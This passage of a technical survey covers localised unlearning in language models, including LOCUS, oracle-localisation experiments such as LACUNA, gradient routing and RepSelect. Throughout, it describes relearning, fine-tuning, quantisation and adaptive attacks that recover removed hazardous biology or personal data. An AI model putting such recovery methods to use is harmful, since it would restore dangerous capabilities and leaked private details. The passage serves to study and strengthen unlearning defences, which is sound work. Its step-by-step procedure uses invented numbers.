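averaged over the pairs, where $\beta$ sets the importance of the second test.

Suppose a swap lowers the margin on the hazardous prompt from 4.0 to 1.5, and the reverse swap raises the margin on the harmless prompt from 0.5 to 1.3. With $\beta = 1$, the score is 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. The two tests complement each other when a model holds two copies of a fact. Disabling either copy may change little because the other still works, while inserting one may be enough to produce the answer. Causal tracing uses only the second kind of test.

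LOCUS scores whole layers first, then the attention and MLP blocks in the best layers, then the individual matrices in the best blocks. Within the selected matrices, it uses an attribution score to choose individual weights for the mask. This saves a lot of computation, but the first step could miss a fact spread thinly over many layers.

On Qwen3-8B, Das and Roy varied the share of weights that LOCUS could edit:

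| Editable share of the weights | Average WMDP accuracy (%) | Utility retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.1 | 100 |
| 1% | 41.2 | 96.1 |
| 5% | 38.8 | 91.8 |

Editing only 0.1% of the weights left accuracy at 53.7%. Editing 1% achieved most of the forgetting; that is about 80 million weights, less than half a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The top fifth of modules accounted for 58% of the total causal effect and the rest was spread thinly across the model, so the search didn't isolate a compact store of knowledge.

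In the main comparison, LOCUS lowered average accuracy to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of utility, while gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of utility. LOCUS also removes particular directions from the selected matrices and restricts its gradients, so we cannot tell from this difference how much the search for a location contributed. Accuracy after LOCUS was still nearly 14 percentage points above guessing, so a good deal of the knowledge was usable even before any attack.

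Unlike KUDA and ZeroUnlearn, LOCUS has evidence on relearning. Das and Roy retrained on the target subject or trained low-rank adapters to undo the edit, and report that the knowledge returned more slowly than with other methods. Strong enough retraining still recovered part of it.

### When the location map goes out of date

Every method that traces once assumes that the map remains accurate while training changes the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* challenges this assumption and finds that location maps go stale during training. For scores based on gradients, a little calculus explains why. After the weights have moved by $\Delta$, the gradient of the forget loss is roughly

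$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla \ell_f(\theta) + \nabla^2 \ell_f(\theta)\,\Delta$$

The original ranking holds only while the second term is small compared with the first. Unlearning is meant to change the model's behaviour on this loss, so the second term is unlikely to stay small.

After unlearning weakens the neurons that contributed most to an answer, other neurons account for most of what remains, but the mask excludes them because it is based on the original localisation map.

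*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) revises the target during training. KLUE and Selective Pruning already do this in a simple form by rescoring neurons as they go, whereas FOM-UL keeps its first ranking of layers.

Repeating a causal trace after unlearning is not enough to tell whether a fact is gone or merely suppressed, because tracing depends on the answer's probability. If unlearning has cut that probability to 0.02 in the clean run and it is 0.01 in the corrupted run, restoring a state can hardly produce an effect above 0.01 anywhere. Probes avoid this problem because they use the model's internal state and ignore its output. Another option is to copy the unlearned model, retrain the copy briefly on part of the forget set and trace the facts that come back.

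### One combined procedure

No published experiment has tested all of these signals together, but they can be used in a sensible order. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a developer wants to remove 500 independent facts from Llama-3.1-8B.

1. Set up the held-out relearning test first, with five parts of 100 facts and a limit on lost utility, say two points on MMLU.
2. Trace the original model once. Keep the scores for the subject's last token separate from those for the prompt's last token. Here the MLP scores are high in layers 2 to 11 at the subject and in layers 15 to 20 at the end of the prompt. The early band is the better candidate for fact lookup.
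3. Check the early band with a signal that doesn't rely on the output alone. If the answers fall into a few categories, train probes on each layer. If they don't, use path patching to find the MLPs that feed the extraction stage. Suppose this points to layers 3 to 9.
4. Run short trial edits in several windows, such as layers 3 to 6, 5 to 8 and 6 to 9, with the same loss and a step size tuned for each. Attack them too, because a window that unlearns easily may only be blocking the answer. In this run, layers 3 to 6 exceed the utility limit and layers 6 to 9 recover least.
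5. Start with the MLPs and leave attention frozen. Four full MLPs contain about 705 million weights, or 8.8% of the model. Their last matrices alone contain 235 million, or 2.9%. Narrow the mask further, to modules or single weights, only if the broader edit costs too much utility.
6. Unlearn in short rounds. After each round, copy the model, retrain the copy on one part of the forget set and trace the facts that return in the other parts. If they now run through layers 12 to 14, add those layers to the mask and continue from the unlearned model, not from the copy.
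7. Attack the final model alongside three controls with the same loss and utility: an edit to the whole model, an edit to randomly chosen MLPs of the same total size, and an edit to late layers such as 21 to 24.

Step 7 shows whether the localisation map helped the developer choose a better target. If relearning restores 15 points of accuracy after the localised edit and 40 after each control, the developer has good reason to keep the target. If one of the controls also limits recovery to 15 points, the developer has no reason to prefer the traced layers, however convincing the map looked.

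## Testing whether the right location matters

Two groups of researchers tested whether editing the right location helps by training new knowledge into weights they had chosen in advance. They then edited exactly those weights, an approach called *oracle localisation*. Lee and colleagues found that oracle edits did no better than edits to randomly chosen neurons. But in *LACUNA*, a testbed that Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues released in July 2026, an oracle edit removed nearly all of the planted data. With one exception, it also resisted an attack at least as well as the methods that were not given the data's location.

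### Scored neurons against random ones

Lee and colleagues began with ordinary TOFU models, without planting anything in them. They tested three ways of scoring value vectors: WAGLE, MemFlex, and a simple score that multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, designed MemFlex for requests that cover only part of what a model knows about someone. A model might have to forget where J.K. Rowling lives but remember which books she wrote. The method works as follows:

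1. Replace the answer to a forget-set question with a random one and compute the gradient of the training loss. Do this five times and average the gradients.
2. Do the same for the retain set.
3. Select each module (here, a low-rank adapter attached to the model) whose forget gradient $G_f$ is large and points in a different direction from its retain gradient $G_r$:

$$\cos(G_f, G_r) < \mu \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert G_f \rVert > \sigma$$

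4. Train only those modules, with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 5. MemFlex skips a module with a cosine of 0.97 and a forget gradient of length 8, because changing it would probably disturb retained knowledge. It selects a module with a cosine of 0.4 and a forget gradient of length 7. Tian and colleagues report that MemFlex improved success by about 8% on average in tests on two 7-billion-parameter models. On private data, its forgetting was only modest, so the advantage came from better retention.

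The gradients in step 1 show which modules would have to change most for the model to learn a random answer. These may not be the modules that store the true answer.

Lee and colleagues used each method to select about 10% of the value vectors in the model, trained those vectors with NPO, and compared the results with three random selections of the same size. They used two measures:

- AUES, the area under the extraction strength curve, covers the whole course of unlearning. Lee and colleagues unlearn until the model can reproduce almost none of the forget set, then blend the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%. For each blend, they plot extraction strength on the retain set against one minus extraction strength on the forget set. An ideal method would score close to 1.
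- MU95 looks at a single point, where the model has lost 5% of its original utility. It gives the logarithm of the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a retrained model. Zero is perfect, and more negative numbers are worse.

For example, suppose a method keeps all of the retain set at the start, 80% halfway to complete forgetting, and 20% at complete forgetting. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area under them of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

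| Value vectors trained | Llama-3.1-8B, AUES | Llama, MU95 | OLMo-2-7B, AUES | OLMo, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation score | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| No unlearning | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |

Random selection had the best score in every column. Its lead over WAGLE in AUES on Llama is within the noise, but most of the other gaps are too large to dismiss. None of the edits came close to matching a retrained model.

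WAGLE and MemFlex were not designed to score value vectors, so Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE in its original form on Llama, training 80% of the individual weights. Random selection still did better, with an MU95 of −11.40 compared with −13.54 for WAGLE. In their own TOFU experiment, Jia and colleagues had found that WAGLE did slightly better than random selection.

The step sizes hint at why the scores failed. Lee and colleagues tuned the step size for each selection, and randomly chosen vectors needed steps six times as large as vectors chosen by WAGLE or by activation. The scores apparently found vectors with more influence on the forget loss, but those vectors may also have more influence on everything else the model does.

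### Planting the forget set in a tenth of the value vectors

These failures could mean that current methods look in the wrong place, or that no particular place matters. Lee and colleagues separated the two explanations with a controlled experiment:

1. Train a model on the TOFU retain set, with every weight free to change. This model also serves as the ideal result, since it has never seen the forget set.
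2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train the forget set into the model by changing only those.
3. Choose another 10% at random from the remaining value vectors.
4. Starting from the model made in step 2, unlearn the forget set in the planted vectors (the oracle edit). Then start again from the same model and unlearn it in the other vectors (the random edit).

The test used five sets of random choices and four losses. One of these losses, WGA, is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

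| Model and loss | AUES, random | AUES, oracle | MU95, random | MU95, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
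| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

The oracle edit did better in nine of the sixteen comparisons and worse in seven. None of the differences was significant (p = 0.31 to 0.72). Five runs can miss a small effect, so these results don't prove that the two locations are equally good. For AUES, though, any effect must be small. The two locations' average scores never differed by more than 0.007, while switching from DPO to NPO on Llama raised the score by almost 0.13. The MU95 results are less conclusive. With NPO on Llama, the oracle edit scored 0.9 better, but individual runs varied by more than that.

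The result also held on LUME, a dataset of invented personal records, where AUES was 0.482 for the oracle edit and 0.473 for the random one.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the loss on the model's answers with a more direct target. They trained each layer's MLP to reproduce the output of the same MLP in the model that had never seen the forget set. Editing the random vectors matched these outputs about as well as editing the planted ones.

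This is possible because an MLP adds up the contributions of its neurons. Suppose planting a fact moved one neuron's value vector by 4 units in some direction, and that neuron has an activation of 0.5 on the relevant question. The MLP's output then shifts by 2 units. The oracle edit can move the vector back by 4 units. The random edit can't move that vector, but it can move the value vector of another neuron, which has an activation of 0.4 on the same question, by 5 units in the opposite direction. Both edits give the same output.

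After the random edit, however, the planted vector still contains the fact, and the second neuron only suppresses it, like the spurious unlearning neurons that Yang and colleagues described. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their unlearned models, so their experiment can't show whether unlearning removed a fact or only suppressed it.

### Planting personal data in single weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge in single weights instead of value vectors, and they did attack the unlearned models. They continued pretraining two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with material about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights, scattered at random through all but the last two layers. Material about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change every weight.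 With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful.

For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number), the test used 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, and the model had memorised the details of all of them. The people to forget came from three of the groups and those to retain from the other three, so the two sets' details were stored in different weights.

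Their oracle method uses gradient difference and can change only the weights of the three forget groups. They compared it with SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which edited layers 4 to 8 on the strength of earlier causal tracing work. The table gives results for email addresses. Forget and retain scores are the percentage of answer tokens the model got right, and the MMLU columns show the change in percentage points:

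| Method | 1B, forget | 1B, retain | 1B, MMLU | 7B, forget | 7B, retain | 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100 | −1.8 | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |

The oracle did well on both models. SimNPO came close to it on the smaller model but lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, so the two methods' edits to the 7B model are not comparable at equal utility.

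The perfect retain scores are weak evidence of selective forgetting, because the forget and retain sets always contained different kinds of detail, such as licence numbers to forget and email addresses to retain. A method that suppresses licence numbers in general can therefore still get a perfect retain score. Boglioni and colleagues paired the sets this way because some methods struggled when both contained the same kind of detail. The oracle has a further advantage, because its mask freezes the weights that hold the retained people's details.

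### What localisation precision measures

*LACUNA* also measures whether unlearning changed the planted weights. Its *localisation precision* is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight changed more than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. If two planted weights changed by 5 and 3 and two other weights changed by 4 and 1, the planted weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so the precision is 0.75. Choosing which weights to change at random would give about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores based on the direction of the change and credited each method with its best result.

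On email addresses in the 1B model, precision was 0.500 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.915 for the oracle. Scores were almost the same for the other details and the 7B model. The oracle's high score follows from its mask, so it only confirms that the measure works. SimNPO's score is more informative because SimNPO made the model forget most of the email addresses while barely favouring the weights that stored them. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can lose an answer through edits elsewhere.

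The scores for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are harder to interpret. Both methods choose whole matrices to edit, but Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random, so every large matrix contains about the same share of them. Choosing any of these matrices would give a precision of about 0.5 unless the method also favoured the planted weights inside it. Boglioni and colleagues also looked inside the selected matrices and found no improvement. But the test still can't show whether a method finds the right layer or module, because the planted data isn't concentrated in any of them.

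### Attacking the oracle edit

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten details would resurface by fine-tuning each unlearned model on questions about other people whose details it had memorised. These people were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their details revealed at least once.

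AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. But the oracle and SimNPO resisted the attack equally well on phone and licence numbers. In one of the licence-number tests, they leaked the same people's numbers, which may have been hard to forget. Boglioni and colleagues don't explain why MemFlex leaked nobody's phone number on the 7B model. That model leaked much less than the 1B model in general, and they don't know whether it had forgotten more thoroughly or the attack was too weak for it.

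The attack was mild. Boglioni and colleagues reused the recipe that had first taught the models to answer questions, which trains low-rank adapters only in the last two layers, where there are no planted weights. The attack can therefore reopen a blocked route to the output, but it does not change the edited weights in the earlier layers. It is also weaker than Deeb and Roger's held-out test, because the people in the retraining data had never been unlearned, so training on them did not directly reverse the unlearning. An attacker who retrained every weight on data about half of the forgotten people might recover much more, including from the oracle edit.

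### Separating location from loss

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their experiment can't establish this, because the oracle differs from the methods it is compared with in both loss and location. They report no run that applied gradient difference to a random mask of the same size or to the whole model.

MemFlex comes closest to such a control because it also combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. But on the 1B model, the oracle trained for 200 epochs and weighted the forget loss five times as heavily as the retain loss, while MemFlex trained for 20 epochs and weighted the forget loss less than a third as heavily as the retain loss. The oracle might have leaked less simply because its unlearning was more aggressive. Yang and colleagues had already shown with SSIUU that changing the loss can greatly reduce recovery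 even when the set of editable weights stays the same.

Separating the effect of location from the effect of the loss would take four runs on the same planted model: gradient difference and SimNPO, each with the oracle mask and with a random mask of equal size. If location matters, the model should leak less with the oracle mask than with the random mask under both losses. If the difference in leakage is small under both, the oracle's good results came from its loss or its settings.

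The random mask has to come from the same pool of weights as the mask it is compared with. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, in which a model forgets old abilities while an adapter learns new ones. When the gradient mask used weights from only one of the adapter's two matrices and the random mask used weights from both, the two seemed equally good at limiting forgetting. When both masks used only that one matrix, the random mask did better in all seven runs. This comparison was still imperfect because the gradient mask contained nearly twice as many weights.

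### Whether the two experiments disagree

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured how much a model forgets for a given loss of retained knowledge. SimNPO's results in *LACUNA* are consistent with theirs on this measure, since the 1B model forgot well even though SimNPO did not target the planted weights. The oracle's clearest advantage was its resistance to an attack, and Lee and colleagues did not test resistance.

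Both results would follow if an answer could be suppressed from many places in a model but removed only where it is stored. Deeb and Roger's stress test supports this idea, because retraining brought back birthdays that unlearning had only blocked in later layers. Guo, Syed and colleagues' experiment supports it less, because random selections resisted relearning about as well as the fact-lookup layers. Neither group has reported the most direct test, which would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment and then retrain both edited models on part of the forget set.

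The experiments also differ in where the models stored retained knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained every weight on the retain set before adding the forget set, so the oracle edit could damage retained knowledge as easily as the random edit could. In *LACUNA*, knowledge about the retained people was stored in separate weights, which the oracle edit didn't change. This could explain why the oracle edit protected retained knowledge so well in *LACUNA* but had no advantage in Lee and colleagues' experiment, even if the models store the knowledge to be forgotten in the same way.

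The size of the unit being edited may matter too. Lee and colleagues planted facts by changing only value vectors and froze the weights that determine when each neuron fires. Boglioni and colleagues planted details across both attention and MLP matrices, so an edit could miss them in more ways. No experiment has varied the unit while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed.

### How far planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

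In ordinary training, every weight can change in response to every text, so nothing confines a fact to a chosen tenth of the neurons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to models trained this way. They chose 10% partly because a model restricted to that share of value vectors learned the forget set about as well as an unrestricted one.

*LACUNA* is closer to pretraining in that the models learned the planted details alongside ordinary text. But they saw far more text about each invented person than they would about a real private individual, who might appear in a few web pages. Of roughly 7.7 billion tokens in the mixture, 3.4 billion concerned the invented people, or about 2.8 million tokens per person.

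Planted knowledge may also be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger found this with random birthdays, and *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) adds evidence from models that handle both images and text. It compared real faces with synthetic ones, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Accuracy on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster during unlearning.

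The content of the planted text also matters. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on short children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorised them. For comparison, they did the same with stories that had random strings of tokens attached. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switch them off. One localisation method removed the random strings with little damage but worked less well on the ordinary stories. They also proved that, in training, a simplified network tends to memorise natural text using the same features that support its general ability.

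A licence number is more like a random string than a fact about virology is. If ordinary knowledge shares its weights with general ability, an oracle mask for that knowledge would have to include those weights, and editing them would make the model less useful. The clean separation between forgotten and retained people in *LACUNA* may therefore be the most favourable case for localisation, even though *LACUNA* scatters the details at random, which makes them unusually hard to find.

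### Deciding the location during training

Developers who have not yet pretrained a model can choose where it will store sensitive knowledge and delete that part later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that *LACUNA* uses to plant its data. The method masks gradients differently for each piece of training text. For unlearning, it adds extra neurons to the model, directs most of what the model learns from the forget set into them, and deletes them after training.

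Their relearning results were mixed. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, deleted those neurons and retrained the model on 64 of the stories. Once they corrected for the general damage from routing, the model resisted relearning only about as well as a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without the forest stories resisted best.

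They also tried to isolate virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing just 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine":

| Loss (higher is worse) | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology text | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons damaged performance on general text even more than on virology. A short repair on general text, followed by retraining on two virology documents, undid nearly all of the general damage but left virology performance 0.18 worse than before the deletion. This shows some localisation, though the remaining effect on virology is only about a tenth of the initial one.

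This is difficult partly because the rest of the model can come to depend on the neurons developers plan to delete. Ghosal and colleagues saw this when they routed repeated stories into separate neurons. The model learned general text less well, and it got even worse when they deleted those neurons.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses selective gradient masking to train a model to work without the weights that will later be removed. The method reserves one attention head and a few MLP neurons in each layer. Text labelled as part of the forget set can update only these reserved weights. Training switches them off for text labelled as safe, so the rest of the model is trained without them. All other text trains the model normally. After training, developers set the reserved weights to zero.

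They used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The table shows how much retraining the model needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 325 | 85 million |
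| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The attacker therefore needed two thirds as much biology text as the original training had used, which looks more like learning the subject again than recovering it. The method needed roughly 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The comparison with RMU doesn't isolate the effect of location, since the two methods differ in almost everything else. The model's similarity to models that never saw the biology articles is better evidence that little of the subject remained outside the reserved weights. Some of the resistance to relearning may come from the model's slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction loss, not the ability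 to answer dangerous questions.

Routing helps when a developer can't label all of the sensitive text. If they could, leaving that text out of training would be simpler. After labelled text has made the reserved weights useful for a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update those weights too, an effect called *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as if it had been trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

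In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They add a small MLP module to each layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and can switch each subject off separately. In an 800-million-parameter model, switching a subject off resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens nearly as well as leaving the subject out of training. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training. When half of the labels were missing, the model predicted text on the switched-off subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled text instead raised that figure to 85%.

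In these experiments, text on a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights half of the time, yet switching off the module still removed most of the capability. It may be enough for the module to learn a subject sooner than the shared weights do, because once the module predicts the text well, the shared weights have less left to learn. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports even larger experiments, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it adds the modules after pretraining.

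All of these methods require developers to decide before training which subjects they may want to remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead make every source removable. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, all articles shared 500 neurons, and each article also used its own random set of 100 from a pool of 8,000 others. Turning off an article's set removed most facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the method resisted a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

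Whether the removal is permanent depends on how developers carry it out. A company that serves the model itself can leave the article's set of neurons inactive, but the weights still hold the facts. Before releasing the weights, it would have to set those 100 neurons to zero, which removes 1.25% of the pool in each layer and slightly shrinks the set of every other article that uses some of them. After about 55 such deletions, half of the pool would be gone.

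## Restricting the direction of the update within a layer

A mask either lets training change a weight or freezes it. If the same weights serve both forgotten and retained knowledge, no mask can separate the two. Xiao, Mo and colleagues argue in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* that this overlap makes it hard to use importance scores to find weights that matter only to the forget set. Training can instead change many weights, but only in combinations, called *directions*, that mainly affect the forget set.

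### How unlearning one fact damages another

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B forget "The capital of France is Paris". Its cosine similarity was 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.04 with the update for the Paris fact in Portuguese. Unlearning the English sentence would therefore damage the Madrid fact far more than it would damage the Paris fact in Portuguese.

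The reason lies in how training computes an update. For one matrix, and leaving out the step size, it is a sum over tokens:

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ holds the activations entering the matrix at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. The activations just before "Paris" and "Madrid" are almost the same, because most of what they encode is general, such as the fact that the name of a capital should come next. An update built from them makes "Paris" less likely partly by damaging the model's ability to use this general information.

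This would explain why retraining on some facts brings back others. Retraining on other capitals would repair the general ability, and "Paris" would return with it. Sondej and Yang found some support for this in 50 unlearning runs on hazardous questions. Before the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, most of what it forgot stayed forgotten after an attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. But the lasting forgetting always came first, so the timing may matter as well as the rise in loss.

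They also tried masks on the Paris update, using the capital of Italy to predict which parts would harm the Madrid fact. With a mask over single weights, the remaining damage to the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. A coarser mask that removed whole rows and columns of the matrix lowered this to 5%, because the damage ran along rows and columns. This test covers only one fact.

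### Principal components in two dimensions

Even a single row or column can mix general and specific information. Suppose the activations entering a matrix are just two numbers. On biology text, they usually rise and fall together, which marks the topic as biology, while small differences between them mark particular facts. The first *principal component* of these activations is the direction in which they vary most, here (1, 1). The second is the direction at right angles to it, (1, −1).

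One token has the activations (6, 4), which equal 5 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). About 96% of the squared length lies along the shared direction, (1, 1), so an ordinary update would mostly change how the model handles biology in general. Masking either number still leaves half of the squared length along that direction. For example, masking the second gives (6, 0), or 3 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1). Dividing the shared part of the original activations by ten gives (1.5, −0.5), which is only 20% shared.

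### How RepSelect filters the update

RepSelect, from Sondej and colleagues, applies this idea to the MLP matrices and leaves attention unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Train a low-rank adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly. Keep the adapter switched on for step 2, then discard it.
2. Go through the forget set once and add up the gradient of the unlearning loss for each matrix, without changing the model.
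3. Apply *singular value decomposition* to each summed gradient. This splits the matrix into a list of patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value.
4. Damp the 512 strongest patterns on the input side, and then again on the output side.
5. Change the model once, using the filtered gradient.

On the input side, step 4 turns an activation vector $a$ into

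$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the input direction of pattern $i$, $\lambda_i$ is its singular value, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k = 512$ singular values. With singular values of 10 and 1, this is the division by ten in the example above. Directions outside the top 512 stay as they were.

Damping both sides reverses the order of the strongest patterns, so the pattern that would have dominated an ordinary update contributes least. If three patterns have strengths 10, 5 and 1, the first damping makes all three equal to 1, and the second makes them 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

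### Where the attacker's update goes

Sondej and colleagues studied the activations entering the MLP at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, with hazardous biology from WMDP as the forget set. They ranked the principal components of these activations by how much they varied on forget text. The strongest components corresponded to general words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the". In a smaller Llama model, a weak component responded most to sentences about one laboratory method for a particular strain of rotavirus.

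They then fine-tuned the original model on forget text for 50 steps, as an attacker might. The top 50 components held 34% of the part of this update that lay within the components they analysed, compared with 33% to 41% for the ordinary unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. An evenly spread update would have had 12.5% in the top 50 if they analysed 400 components, as their variance figures for this layer suggest. Ordinary unlearning and the attack therefore favour the same directions. But about two thirds of the attacker's analysed update lay outside the top 50, and the percentages exclude any part of an update outside the analysed components.

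The strongest components, which RepSelect damps, are "shared" in the sense that retain text also varies more along them, at about 0.45% of its variance per component, compared with 0.04% for the weak ones. In relative terms, though, they are more typical of the forget set than the weak ones are. The top ten account for 19.3% of the variance on forget text and 4.5% on retain text, a ratio of 4.3, while the ratio for components 300 to 400 is only 1.4. A score based on the ratio of forget to retain activity, like the one in Forget-Retain Pruning, might therefore favour the directions that RepSelect avoids.

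Sondej and colleagues also prove that if the attacker's update is proportional to the forget gradient, the share of it outside the top $k$ patterns is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With strengths of 10, 5 and 1 and $k = 2$, that is 1/126, or 0.8%. An attack of this kind would hardly change an edit confined to the remaining directions, but the attacker may still be able to restore the answer through other directions without undoing the edit.

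### Recovery within one utility budget

In the main experiments, every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a fixed small amount. Sondej and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models on half of the hazardous biology questions, reworded as statements, and measured the probability of the correct answers to the other half:

| Answer probability (%), Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
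|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| After retraining on the other half | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| After retraining on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| After 4-bit quantisation | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

After the strongest of these attacks, the RepSelect model assigned the correct answers less than a quarter of the probability that the original model did. MMLU accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 64.0% before unlearning.

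Most of RepSelect's advantage over NPO existed before the attack, because NPO could remove very little within the budget. Retraining restored 1.8 points after RepSelect and 1.1 after NPO, but RepSelect had removed 14 points and NPO only 2.3. The tight budget does not seem to explain the gap. When Sondej and colleagues varied the budget a hundredfold, RepSelect's score after the attack ranged from 7.7% to 0.5%, while every other method stayed above 11%. RepSelect's lowest scores came with lower MMLU accuracy, which fell from about 71% to 49% at the loosest budget.

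RepSelect worked less well on behaviour than on facts. In one test, retraining the RepSelect model raised the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse from 12.8% to 17.8%, above the original model's starting level of 15.6%. Across three models and five datasets, the reduction in answer probability that remained after retraining was still 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method, though on some datasets the competing methods had achieved almost nothing.

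### Adaptive attacks and ablations

An attacker who knows how RepSelect works could target the directions it edits. Sondej and colleagues tested this attack by filtering the attacker's updates in the same way. On hazardous biology, ordinary retraining raised the RepSelect model's answer probability from 1.7% to 3.3%, but the adaptive attack raised it only to 2.3%. A second version, which completely removed the top 512 directions from the attacker's update, reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary retraining in a separate experiment. Larger steps did not help, and the largest destroyed the model.

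These attacks were weaker than ordinary retraining, perhaps because they didn't use the directions in which the retraining text provides the strongest signal. A stronger attack may still be possible, such as one that uses all directions but takes larger steps along those with a weak signal.

The ablations support the use of the filter. Without damping, the method failed to unlearn within the budget. Sondej and colleagues also confined the update to one band of principal components at a time, and lower-variance bands usually gave more forgetting and less recovery. Results improved as the number of damped directions increased to 128, then changed little up to 1,024. Removing the adapter in step 1 made no difference on WMDP but lost between 14% and 66% of the benefit on the other datasets.

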